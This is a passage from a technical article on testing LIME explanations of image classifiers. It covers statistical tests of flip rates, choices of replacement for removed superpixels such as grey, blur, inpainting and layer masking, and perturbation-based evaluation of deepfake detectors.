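None of these controls detects the error that LIME and the test share when both use the same fill. If a black patch over one superpixel happens to look like part of a crossword, LIME may rank that superpixel first and beat the random control, even though the superpixel's original content had little to do with the change in prediction. Using a different fill for the test makes this less likely.

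### Testing the difference

With 70 flips in 100 pictures, the flip rate itself is uncertain. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a percentage from a sample of this size. For a rate $\hat p$ in $n$ pictures, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 60% to 78% for LIME. For a random control at 62%, it gives about 52% to 71%.

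Only 8 of the 70 points are due to LIME's ranking. A tester could get the other 62 without LIME, by removing random superpixels. Not all of those flips are due to missingness bias, since random superpixels sometimes contain real evidence too.

The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the 8 points are real, because both tests used the same pictures. Some pictures flip under almost any mask and others never do, and neither kind helps to tell LIME from random. McNemar's test uses only the pictures on which the two disagree. If $b$ pictures flip only with LIME's superpixels and $c$ flip only with random ones, the version in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), a study of language models, is

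$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Two sets of results with the same flip rates can lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both flip | 60 | 44 |
| Only LIME's flip | 10 | 26 |
| Only random flip | 2 | 18 |
| Neither flips | 28 | 12 |
| McNemar's $\chi^2$ | 4.08 | 1.11 |
| *p*-value | 0.04 | 0.29 |
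| 95% interval for the difference | 1 to 15 points | −5 to 21 points |

In the first case, LIME's ranking probably does better than chance, though perhaps by very little. In the second, the data are compatible with no advantage. If disagreements are that common, a tester would need roughly 540 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two flip rates alone, so a study should publish the four counts.

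Using one random set per picture makes the control noisy, so it is better to draw ten or more. But like repeated LIME runs, extra draws for one picture don't add to the sample size, and counting each as a separate pair would make the *p*-value far too small. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, had the same problem with repeated runs of each test scene and used a bootstrap that resampled whole scenes, keeping each scene's runs together.

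The tester would first subtract each picture's random flip rate from its LIME result. A picture that flips when LIME's superpixels are removed (1) and in six of ten random draws (0.6) scores 0.4. The tester then draws 100 pictures with replacement from the original 100, averages their scores, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for confidence loss, and so does the paired t-test that *CASE* uses, provided that each picture contributes a single difference.

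## What to put in place of a removed superpixel

A random control shows how much damage a mask does by itself. Changing the replacement can reduce that damage. Nearly every removal test builds the masked picture in the same way:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot r$$

Here $m$ is 1 for removed pixels and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $r$ is the replacement, such as black, grey, blur or generated content. Most image classifiers need a complete grid of pixels, so the tester can't leave the removed pixels empty, and every choice of $r$ adds new content to the image.

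### Lost content, new colour and shape

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example of a drop in probability that lost content alone can hardly explain. A classifier gave the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of one. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out background superpixels and leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003. The background mask covered more of the picture and may have hidden real evidence. But the probability fell less when a generative model filled the same regions with plausible scenery, so the grey itself probably caused much of the drop.

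*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes three effects of a mask. The mask hides content, it adds a new colour, and its shape can reveal what it hides. For example, a black patch shaped like a pair of sunglasses still looks a lot like sunglasses.

To study the effect of shape, they masked the main object in pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the outline. Accuracy was higher on average with the broken masks, partly because these left some of the object visible. That advantage is the same for every replacement, so a smaller gap between intact and broken masks suggests the outline is helping the network. The gap was smaller for black and grey than for layer masking, a method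 designed to hide the outline as well as the content. It was especially small for sunglasses and obelisks, whose colours are close to black or grey. For T-shirts, it could even be negative, meaning the network did better when the mask covered the shirt exactly.

This leak can make LIME look worse than it is. If its top superpixels cover the sunglasses exactly, the model may still predict sunglasses from the shape of the hole. The risk arises because superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, and it is probably greatest with SAM, which often outlines a whole object.

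The new colour can also push the network towards a different class. With black masks, the network often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. A removal test would count that flip in LIME's favour, even though the black colour probably led to the new class.

### Black, grey, average colours and blur

Replacing a superpixel with black changes nothing if the superpixel is already black. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a handwritten digit and a linear classifier. One superpixel contained only black pixels, so LIME gave it a weight of zero under black replacement, even though the classifier's coefficients there were large.

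Grey usually lowers accuracy less than black, but how much less depends on the network's training. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked more and more random 16 × 16 squares with black or grey (the average colour of ImageNet) and measured the area under the accuracy curve. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the area was 0.181 with black and 0.240 with grey. For one trained on images with grey patches, it was 0.651 with black and 0.723 with grey.

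Without such training, grey can badly distort LIME's data. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of LIME's grey-masked copies, 500 for each of 200 pictures. Their classifier assigned about 20.5% of them to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. It gave many copies a near-zero probability for the class being explained, whichever superpixels were hidden, which leaves the surrogate model little to fit except noise.

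By default, LIME fills a removed superpixel with its own average colour, which often leaves too much of the image's information in place. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, masked all but one segment of a picture that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. Filling the masked segments with black lowered the probability to 9%, but filling them with their average colours lowered it only to 77%. The coloured patches kept enough of the dog's outline and colouring for the classifier to recognise it.

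Sokol and Flach tested eight colour schemes on 100 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 5 to 40 segments. Filling segments with their average colour changed the original class's probability less than any solid colour did, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. They conclude that testers should avoid average colours. Average colours do remove too little, but Sokol and Flach treat a larger change as better removal, and some of the change from a bright pink or green patch is surely missingness bias.

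Blur has the same weakness as average colours. Agarwal and Nguyen segmented the bird in each of 1,000 pictures and replaced it in four ways. Inception-v3 had classified 92.3% of the originals correctly.

| Replacement for the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

In a separate test on 2,000 pictures, blurring the entire picture still left an average probability of 0.32 for the original class. A removal test that uses blur can therefore fail to flip a prediction because the blurred superpixels still contain evidence for the class.

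But the replacement that gives the lowest accuracy isn't necessarily the best. Noise gave the lowest accuracy in the bird test, although it left the bird's silhouette visible. The pictures looked nothing like photographs, which may be why the network misclassified them. A network can also classify some birds correctly from their habitat, so accuracy may stay above chance even when the bird is completely removed.

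In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, replacing superpixels with blur instead of black reversed the order of the networks by deletion AUC. The small vision transformer's score rose from 0.221 with black to 0.693 with blur, while ResNet's rose from 0.486 to 0.559. Black is the more sensible choice for these wafer maps because it is their background colour and blur can preserve a compact defect.

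Other kinds of images may have no such natural choice. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that in medical images, the absence of a signal can be diagnostically meaningful. It tested replacements including the image's mean value and the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the results depended on the value used. For tissue slides, *IBO* (2024) describes drawing random values from the image's intensity range. These values are more realistic than black but can still leave artefacts.

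### Inpainting

Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G inpaints the hidden superpixels instead of greying them out. It gives the picture and the mask to DeepFill, a generative model that fills the gaps with content that fits the surroundings. The rest of the LIME procedure, including the surrogate model, stays the same.

LIME-G improved the deletion AUC from 0.136 to 0.117 on 2,000 pictures from ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. Random heatmaps scored 0.208 and 0.215. This is good evidence for inpainting, because the deletion test set pixels to a constant value, which should have favoured ordinary LIME. The two methods were about equal on another measure, based on cropping the picture to the most important region.

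Ten years after LIME, Lindl and colleagues updated the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. Their method, LILI, also expands each hidden superpixel by a few pixels before filling it, because the inpainter may otherwise redraw the object that the tester wants to remove. In one picture, the mask covered three rose hips but left traces of them around its border, and LaMa used the traces to reconstruct the fruit. Expanding the mask hid the traces, and LaMa painted background instead. In another example, inpainting without expansion left the object visible and the classifier's confidence high, while an expansion of 8 pixels removed the object and sharply lowered confidence.

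Expanding the mask can't solve the problem completely. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if a dog's snout is missing, the most likely completion of the picture is another snout. A removal test is particularly prone to this because it hides only a few superpixels and leaves the inpainter plenty of context. An unchanged prediction could then mean that the inpainter had restored the evidence. Expansion also has the drawback of removing parts of neighbouring superpixels that LIME counts as present.

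Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's internal activations on real and altered pictures. A lower score is better. They made five masked copies of each of 10,000 real pictures. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME with average colours 30.5, and LIME-G, which uses the inpainter DeepFill, 56.5. DeepFill surprisingly did worse than flat patches of colour, but LIME hides about half of each picture, which is hard for an older inpainter to fill. Agarwal and Nguyen had already found that DeepFill painted feathers and beaks into the background when given only a bird. A low FID also doesn't show that the inpainter removed anything, since one that restored every hidden object perfectly would get an excellent score but be useless for LIME.

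To measure the quality of the explanations, they used a saliency score:

$$s=\log\bigl(\max(a,0.05)\bigr)-\log p$$

Here $a$ is the share of the picture inside the smallest rectangle that contains the most important regions, and $p$ is the class probability when the classifier is given only that rectangle, enlarged to full size. A rectangle that covers 20% of the picture and has a class probability of 0.8 scores about −1.39. Lower scores are better. Because nothing is filled in, the score doesn't directly favour any replacement.

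Over 100 pictures, the mean score (lower is better) was −1.625 for LIME and −1.816 for LILI with a 3-pixel expansion. At equal area, that difference corresponds to a class probability about 1.21 times as high for LILI. With an 8-pixel expansion, LILI scored only −1.692, slightly worse than LIME-G's −1.744. LILI's advantage therefore depends on the expansion the tester chooses. The study did not include a removal test.

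The two inpainting studies seem to disagree about stability. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G gave more consistent heatmaps than LIME across random samples. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite, with agreement of 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G on Kendall's scale. This may be because the studies used different replacements in ordinary LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey, which often pushed the probability close to zero, while Lindl and colleagues used average colours, which are gentler. Inpainting also adds variation, because what it paints over one superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

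LIME took 4.4 seconds per explanation, LIME-G about 9 and LILI 12 to 13, so the extra computation is modest. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) instead outlines objects in drone pictures with SAM and fills them with Stable Diffusion, a larger image generator. Lindl and colleagues think this approach requires too much computation to scale.

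### Layer masking

Layer masking avoids choosing a replacement for the whole region. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed it for convolutional networks, as a counterpart to token dropping in transformers. It keeps a map of which cells are visible and updates the map as the picture passes through the network. At each layer that combines neighbouring cells, it does the following:

1. Erase the hidden cells, then fill a narrow strip along the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible cells.
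2. Run the layer as usual.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if it depended on at least one visible input cell, and treat the others as hidden.

If $g$ is the original layer and $v$ is 1 for visible cells and 0 for hidden ones, the masked layer computes

$$g_m(x,v)=\bigl(g(\mathrm{Pad}(x,v)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}(v)\bigr)$$

Without the strip, a sharp boundary between the picture and the removed region would strongly activate edge-detecting filters and so reveal the mask's shape. Near the end, the network averages its features over the whole grid. Layer masking divides this average by the visible fraction of the grid, so that hiding half the picture doesn't by itself halve the features.

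In layer masking, an output counts as visible if at least one of its inputs is visible, so the hole shrinks from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, an isolated 16 × 16 hole shrinks to a single cell after the first convolution and pooling layer, and the next 3 × 3 convolution closes it. Later layers use features extrapolated from the surroundings. For small holes, layer masking is thus a very simple kind of inpainting inside the network, although averaging neighbours can't generate a missing part such as a snout.

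Masking the superpixel within the network's layers does much less damage than filling it with a solid colour. In the test with random squares, the ordinary ResNet-50's area under the accuracy curve was 0.577 with this method and 0.240 with grey. However, the tester needs access to the network's layers, so LIME is no longer model-agnostic.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether layer masking gives LIME a better ranking. They used 512 random ImageNet pictures for which ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top three. They divided each picture into about 200 segments and ran LIME with 500 masked copies, using black, grey or layer masking to hide segments. Then they removed LIME's top 20 segments and measured accuracy. The final removal always used grey, whichever method LIME had used. Lower accuracy is better:

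| LIME computed with | Quickshift | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| Grey | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.574 |
| Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.406 |

Within each column, only the replacement used inside LIME changed, so the differences show how strongly that choice affects the ranking. LIME may have picked larger segments in some conditions, which could explain part of the gap for Quickshift and SLIC. But the squares all have the same area, and layer masking's lead over grey was largest for them.

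The result did not hold for every network. In tests on 200 pictures per network, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy for Wide ResNet-50, AlexNet and SqueezeNet. For EfficientNet and MobileNet, both trained with grey patches, LIME computed with grey gave the lowest accuracy under every segmentation. With Quickshift, EfficientNet's accuracy was 0.500 for grey and 0.661 for layer masking. On DenseNet, grey was slightly better for Quickshift and SLIC, while layer masking was much better for squares.

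### Adversarial replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose a replacement that barely changes the picture's appearance but misleads the classifier. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, first makes an adversarial copy of the picture. Starting from the original plus a little noise, it repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Bigl(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

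Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss for the label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the copy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The copy is complete after ten steps. Hsieh and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ so that accuracy falls to about chance when the copy replaces the whole picture. The test then replaces only the explanation's highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the copy.

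They compared this with setting pixels to zero and with interpolation, which replaces missing pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours plus a little noise. Interpolation comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which used it instead of a generative model because the generated pictures had artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. The image tests used three convolutional networks and three datasets (pets, ImageNet and brain scans). The explanations were gradient-based heatmaps and relatives of Grad-CAM, not LIME.

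The next table shows the average accuracy loss as the test replaced 5% to 50% of the picture, starting with the most important pixels. Each loss is a share of the loss from replacing the whole picture.

| Replacement | Grad-CAM's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial copy | 0.724 | 0.527 |
| Interpolation | 0.800 | 0.535 |
| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.763 |

When zeros replaced the removed pixels, Grad-CAM's order did no better than a random one, probably because the random pixels were again scattered across the whole picture. The other two replacements clearly distinguished Grad-CAM's order from a random one, with a wider margin for interpolation.

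Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same when they removed the least important pixels first. The adversarial copy gave the most consistent ranking in five of nine combinations of dataset and network, and interpolation did in the other four. On ImageNet, interpolation was the most consistent for all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for the adversarial copy and −0.62 to −0.31 for zeros. For ordinary photographs, these results support using the adversarial copy over zeros but not over interpolation.

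A tester could also copy pixels from an adversarial version of the image into LIME's top superpixels. This would leave most of the original content in place, so it would test the effect of small, targeted changes rather than the effect of removing the superpixels. The regions where such changes alter the classifier's prediction may not be the ones it relied on originally.

### When LIME and the test use the same replacement

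LIME and the test can share an error when they use the same replacement, and a linear classifier shows how far this can go. Suppose its score for "sunglasses" is a constant, minus twice the brightness of a lens, plus the brightness of the sky. The lens has a brightness of 0.1 and the sky 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers, the LIME weights are:

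| Replacement | Lens | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For a linear classifier, each of these weights also equals the drop in score when the tester removes that superpixel with the same replacement. Both explanations therefore pass perfectly when tested with their own replacements, although one ranks the sky first and the other ranks the lens first. The lens gets a negative weight under black because painting it black makes it look even more like sunglasses.

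One reply is that neither ranking is wrong. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices, one of which is how the method removes features. On this view, the replacement is part of the explanation's definition. LIME with black explains what would happen if regions turned black. Testing it with grey measures the effect of a different change, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong.

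This is right about what a LIME weight means, but users usually want to know something broader. Someone who reads that the classifier relied on the lens doesn't expect that to depend on what the lens was replaced with. A test that uses the same replacement as LIME checks whether LIME's weights predict the effects of that kind of removal. The broader claim needs support from tests with several reasonable replacements. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, found that the choice of replacement affects both the explanations and the deletion tests used to judge them.

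On ResNet-50, LIME computed with layer masking beat LIME computed with grey even though the test replaced removed superpixels with grey, so layer masking's advantage can't come from sharing a replacement with the test. On EfficientNet and MobileNet, LIME computed with grey did better in that test. Grey may suit networks that saw it in training, or LIME may have benefited from using the same replacement as the test. Repeating the test with layer masking would help separate these explanations.

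A tester can compare any two replacements by computing LIME with each and testing both rankings with each, which gives four results. Grey and inpainting are a useful pair because they tend to fail in opposite ways. Grey can flip a prediction when little evidence is gone, while inpainting can preserve one by redrawing the object. Each replacement in the test needs its own control with randomly chosen superpixels. Looking at some of the inpainted pictures also helps, because a redrawn snout is easy to see there but can't be identified from the flip rate.

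## Altering the top superpixels instead of masking them

A deepfake detector classifies pictures of faces as real or manipulated. Masking is a poor way to test explanations of these detectors, because a patch of black, noise or blur can itself look like a sign of manipulation. Some researchers therefore change the pixels in the top superpixels only slightly instead of masking them.

### Masking can make a fake look more fake

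In *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) tried the ordinary removal test on the detector XceptionNet. XceptionNet recognised 84% of intact fakes made with DeepFakes, a method that replaces one person's face with another's. They overwrote the top 15% of pixels, or the top 15 segments, with zeros, random values or blur. Accuracy rose above 84% instead of falling for all five explanation methods they tried, including LIME.

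Masking a dog removes the evidence for "dog", but the class "fake" does not correspond to an object that a mask can remove. The detector has learned to recognise traces of tampering, and a mask can add a more obvious irregularity than the one it hides. The accuracy figures were measured only on fakes, so a detector that classified every damaged face as fake would have scored 100%.

But on Celeb-DF, another collection of fakes, masking lowered accuracy for some explanation methods and raised it for others. When Gowrisankar and Thing blurred the whole picture, XceptionNet labelled every DeepFakes image real, probably because the blur had removed the fine traces of tampering.

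Masking can still be informative for some detectors. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs in product reviews. The study blurred the regions highlighted by 17 kinds of heatmap and compared each with a random map. For the final detector, 12 of the 17 beat the random map on edited pictures and 8 beat it on fully generated ones. None beat it for an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited pictures real. Filling regions with average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the superpixel methods' advantage on that earlier detector.

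*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) also found that results depend on the detector. Across 20 generators of fakes, the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps correlated at 0.94 with how well the detector could recognise that generator's fakes. A poor faithfulness score can therefore come from a detector that is bad at recognising the fakes. Masking is still in use, for example in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), which scores its deepfake heatmaps by filling regions with the picture's mean colour.

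### Small changes to one, two or three superpixels

The alternative starts with a fake image and an explanation of why the detector classified it as fake. A search then makes small changes to the pixels inside the top one, two or three superpixels until the detector classifies the image as real or the search reaches a fixed number of attempts. If the explanation has found the regions with the most influence on the output, the search should succeed more often there than elsewhere.

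A limit on the size of the changes is meant to keep the altered face looking the same to a person. As printed, the pseudocode in these studies seems to limit the change at each attempt rather than the total change, so some pixels may change by more than the stated maximum.

Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, ran this test on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. They used 1,270 images for each of four types of manipulation. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face, Face2Face transfers expressions from another video, and NeuralTextures changes expressions around the mouth. The detector was a convolutional network from the EfficientNet family. The researchers divided each image into about 50 SLIC segments, so three segments of average size cover about 6% of it.

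The table shows the detector's accuracy after changes to LIME's top segments. A lower number is better for LIME.

| Manipulation | Intact | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 0.978 | 0.735 | 0.440 | 0.245 |
| Face2Face | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.484 |
| FaceSwap | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.924 | 0.579 | 0.340 | 0.197 |

For DeepFakes, the mean confidence loss was 0.195, 0.408 and 0.539 for one, two and three segments. For FaceSwap it was only 0.087, 0.189 and 0.262. (Tsigos and colleagues call this measure "sufficiency", although it measures the effect of changing the top segments, not whether they are enough on their own.)

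Altering three segments fooled the detector on about 75% of the DeepFakes images it had recognised, but on only 43% of the FaceSwap ones. Tsigos and colleagues conclude that FaceSwap images are harder to explain. However, all five explanation methods did worse on FaceSwap than on DeepFakes, so FaceSwap images may instead be harder to alter successfully. The detector may also rely on evidence spread over more of the face.

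### Is LIME really the best method?

Tsigos and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP, RISE, Grad-CAM++ (a gradient-based heatmap) and SOBOL, which estimates how much each region contributes to variation in the output under random perturbations. LIME came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of manipulation type and number of segments. They conclude that LIME is the most appropriate method for this detector.

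LIME learned its weights from masked pictures, while the test used small alterations, so LIME's lead can't come from using the same replacement as the test. The lead was also large on DeepFakes. With three segments altered, accuracy was 0.245 for LIME and 0.450 for SHAP, the runner-up.

But the comparison favoured LIME in another way, because LIME scored the same SLIC segments that the test altered. The other methods produced their heatmaps without using those segments, and Tsigos and colleagues then averaged each heatmap over them. SOBOL, for example, used an 8 × 8 grid, whose cells can straddle several segments. Averaging could lower the high score of a small but important region.

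Averaging also removes any advantage for large segments, whereas LIME's ranking tends to favour them. LIME's top three segments may therefore have covered more of the face and given the search more pixels to change. A fairer comparison would use the same segments for every method that can score segments directly, and alter the same total area for each method.

The study also didn't try altering random segments, so it can't show how much of the fall in accuracy was due to LIME's ranking. Altering RISE's top three segments, the least effective choice on DeepFakes, still fooled the detector on about 30% of the fakes it had recognised. Altering random segments might have fooled it about as often. The wide gap between RISE and LIME shows that the choice of segments matters, but not how much better than chance either method was.

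On FaceSwap the methods were much closer. With three segments, SHAP beat LIME, 0.543 to 0.559, a difference of about 20 images out of 1,270. The images are not fully independent, because they are ten frames from each of 127 videos.

LIME did worse under the earlier protocol of Gowrisankar and Thing, which needs pairs of real and fake images with the face in a similar position. The protocol uses an explanation of why the detector called the real image real to find the most important segment, then alters the same area in the fake. Tsigos and colleagues ran both protocols on a smaller sample of 150 images per type. The table gives the detector's accuracy for LIME and SOBOL, and lower is again better.

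| Explanation used | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, of the fake | 0.101 | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.265 |
| SOBOL, of the fake | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.571 | 0.388 |
| LIME, of the real picture | 0.367 | 0.473 | 0.599 | 0.299 |
| SOBOL, of the real picture | 0.222 | 0.331 | 0.517 | 0.354 |

With explanations of the real picture, SOBOL did best on three of the four types, SHAP did best on NeuralTextures, and LIME came last on DeepFakes. Tsigos and colleagues defend their own protocol because users want to know why a picture was flagged as fake, which is a good reason to prefer it. The earlier protocol also assumes that the features that make one face look real are in the same place as those that make another look fake. Still, the change in ranking shows that LIME's lead depends on which picture is being explained.

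LIME's ranking may also depend on the detector. In Gowrisankar and Thing's own experiments on FaceForensics++, LIME came last of five methods on XceptionNet for all three manipulation types they tested. On MesoNet, a smaller detector, it came first for Face2Face and fourth for DeepFakes. Picture size mattered too, since enlarging the DeepFakes images from 256 to 299 pixels per side moved LIME from last to fourth on XceptionNet. There is therefore good evidence for LIME on one detector with one set of segments, but only weak evidence for a general ranking of methods.

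### Building LIME from altered pictures

In the follow-up paper *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) used small alterations to compute the explanation as well. They first altered the entire fake slightly, trying to produce a copy that the detector classified as real. Where LIME would normally mask a segment, they inserted the matching segment from this copy. The surrogate model then estimated how much each inserted segment moved the detector's output towards "real".

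Altering the top one, two and three segments chosen by the new version of LIME lowered the detector's accuracy on DeepFakes to 0.673, 0.363 and 0.205, compared with 0.735, 0.440 and 0.245 for ordinary LIME. On FaceSwap, the new version lowered accuracy to 0.790, 0.538 and 0.378. It did better than ordinary LIME in all 12 combinations, by about 10 percentage points on average, but took 20.8 seconds per picture instead of 4.4.

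The obvious objection is that the explanation now comes from the same kind of change that the test uses. Tsigos and colleagues reply that there is no overlap, because the first step alters the whole picture while the test alters only the top segments. The changes do differ, but both are used to find places where small changes move the detector's output towards "real". An explanation built to find such places should do well in a test that scores it on finding them.

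However, the same modification made RISE worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap, and SOBOL worse on Face2Face. The study again did not test random segments. A test with a different kind of change would show whether LIME's gain carries over.

Tsigos and colleagues also argue that altered pictures avoid showing the detector something unlike its training data, because they look almost identical to the original. But a picture that looks normal to a person can still be very unusual for a network, and the search is designed to find changes that the network handles badly. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that perturbed samples are not guaranteed to stay within the model's distribution.

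### Changing everything outside the explanation

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, reverse the test. They hold the explanation's pixels fixed and look for the smallest change to the rest of the picture that alters the prediction. If $E$ is the set of pixels in the explanation and $\delta$ the change, the score is

$$c(E)=\min\bigl\{\lVert\delta\rVert_2:\ \hat c(x+\delta)\neq\hat c(x),\ \delta_i=0\text{ for every } i\in E\bigr\}$$

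where $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A higher score is better: if the explanation contains what matters, the prediction should be hard to change without touching it. Explanations must be about the same size, since anyone could raise the score by adding more pixels. A computer search may also miss the smallest change, in which case it overestimates the score.

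In one example, the network Inception-v3 labelled a picture "Bernese mountain dog". LIME's explanation, covering about 10% of the pixels, scored 0.6297, and a plain square of the same size in the centre of the picture scored 0.6154. LIME's lead was only about 2%, even though the square didn't depend on the classifier. Vu and colleagues still take the lead as a sign that the score works, since LIME should beat a dummy explanation.

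Their test of LIME's sample size is more convincing, although it too used only one picture. With 100 segments, the score rose as LIME used more masked copies, and levelled off between 4,000 and 10,000. One would expect this if extra copies reduce noise in the ranking.

Vu and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP and two other methods on 700 photographs from the Caltech101 collection, using segments that covered about 20% of each picture. SHAP did exceptionally well. They count this in favour of c-Eval because people in earlier experiments had also preferred SHAP. But those preferences are evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

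*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a much worse result for SHAP on essentially the same measure, averaged over explanations of different sizes for 100 ImageNet pictures. SHAP scored 18.25 and a random ranking 17.98, while a search designed to maximise the score reached 31.62. The studies used different networks and pictures, and Vu and colleagues grouped pixels into segments, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

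### Susceptibility and reliance

A region is susceptible if small, well-chosen changes to it can alter the prediction. A classifier relies on a region's content if the prediction depends on what is actually there. The two often go together, but a linear classifier shows how they can come apart. Let $g$ be a positive score that must fall below zero for the prediction to flip, and $w_S$ the list of coefficients for the pixels in a region $S$. Then

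$$\text{smallest change that reaches the boundary}=\frac{g}{\lVert w_S\rVert_2}$$

For a given current score, this depends only on the region's coefficients. In Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers, the loss from masking also depends on what the region contains and what replaces it.

Take a picture with just two regions, each described by its brightness from 0 to 1. The score for "fake" is $2a+5b-3.9$, and the picture has $a=0.90$ and $b=0.52$, which gives a score of 0.5. The tester can either grey out a region, setting its brightness to 0.5, or alter it slightly:

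| Region | Loss when greyed out | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Greying out region A flips the prediction, but greying out region B doesn't. If the test instead allows changes of up to 0.12, altering B flips the prediction and altering A doesn't. B is already close to grey, so greying it out has little effect, but the classifier is very sensitive to changes in it. B also has the higher c-Eval score, because flipping the prediction takes a change of 0.25 to the rest of the image when B is fixed and only 0.10 when A is fixed.

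Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues found a similar split on a real network, a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Alongside a deletion score, they measured how large a change to the top-ranked features was needed to flip the prediction. Lower is better on both measures. SHAP had the best deletion score of all the methods, 143.27 against 314.82 for a random ranking. But its alteration score was 60.02 against 56.11 for the random ranking, so flipping the prediction took a slightly larger change to SHAP's top features than to random ones. A plain gradient map showed the reverse pattern, with a poor deletion score of 276.78 but a good alteration score of 45.53. This makes sense because a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes.

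The mismatch can also arise from how a detector was trained. Gowrisankar and Thing acknowledge that their test may fail on detectors trained to withstand small changes. Such a detector could depend heavily on the mouth and still not change its prediction when the mouth changes slightly. Vu and colleagues avoid this failure by putting no limit on the size of the change. On handwritten digits, their scores for an ordinary network correlated at about 0.76 with those for each of two networks trained to resist small changes.

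Small changes have an advantage when the evidence is an empty area, because a black mask may leave that area unchanged. In the 2021 version of *c-Eval*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4, which would become a 9 if the black space at the top were white.

Another argument for the test is specific to deepfakes. The traces of tampering may be as faint as the changes that the search makes, so a small change could erase the evidence the detector was using. But it could equally leave those traces in place and add a pattern that the detector treats as a sign of a real face, and the flip alone doesn't show which happened. A tester could investigate this with FaceForensics++, because its fakes have real counterparts. Where the two frames line up, the tester could paste the real version of the top superpixels into the fake. This would remove the manipulated content without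 leaving a hole, although the seams might still reveal the edit.

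## Keeping only the top superpixels, and retraining on masked images

Masking the top superpixels shows whether a classifier needs them for its prediction, but not whether they are enough on their own. To test that, a tester masks everything else and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

### Needed or enough

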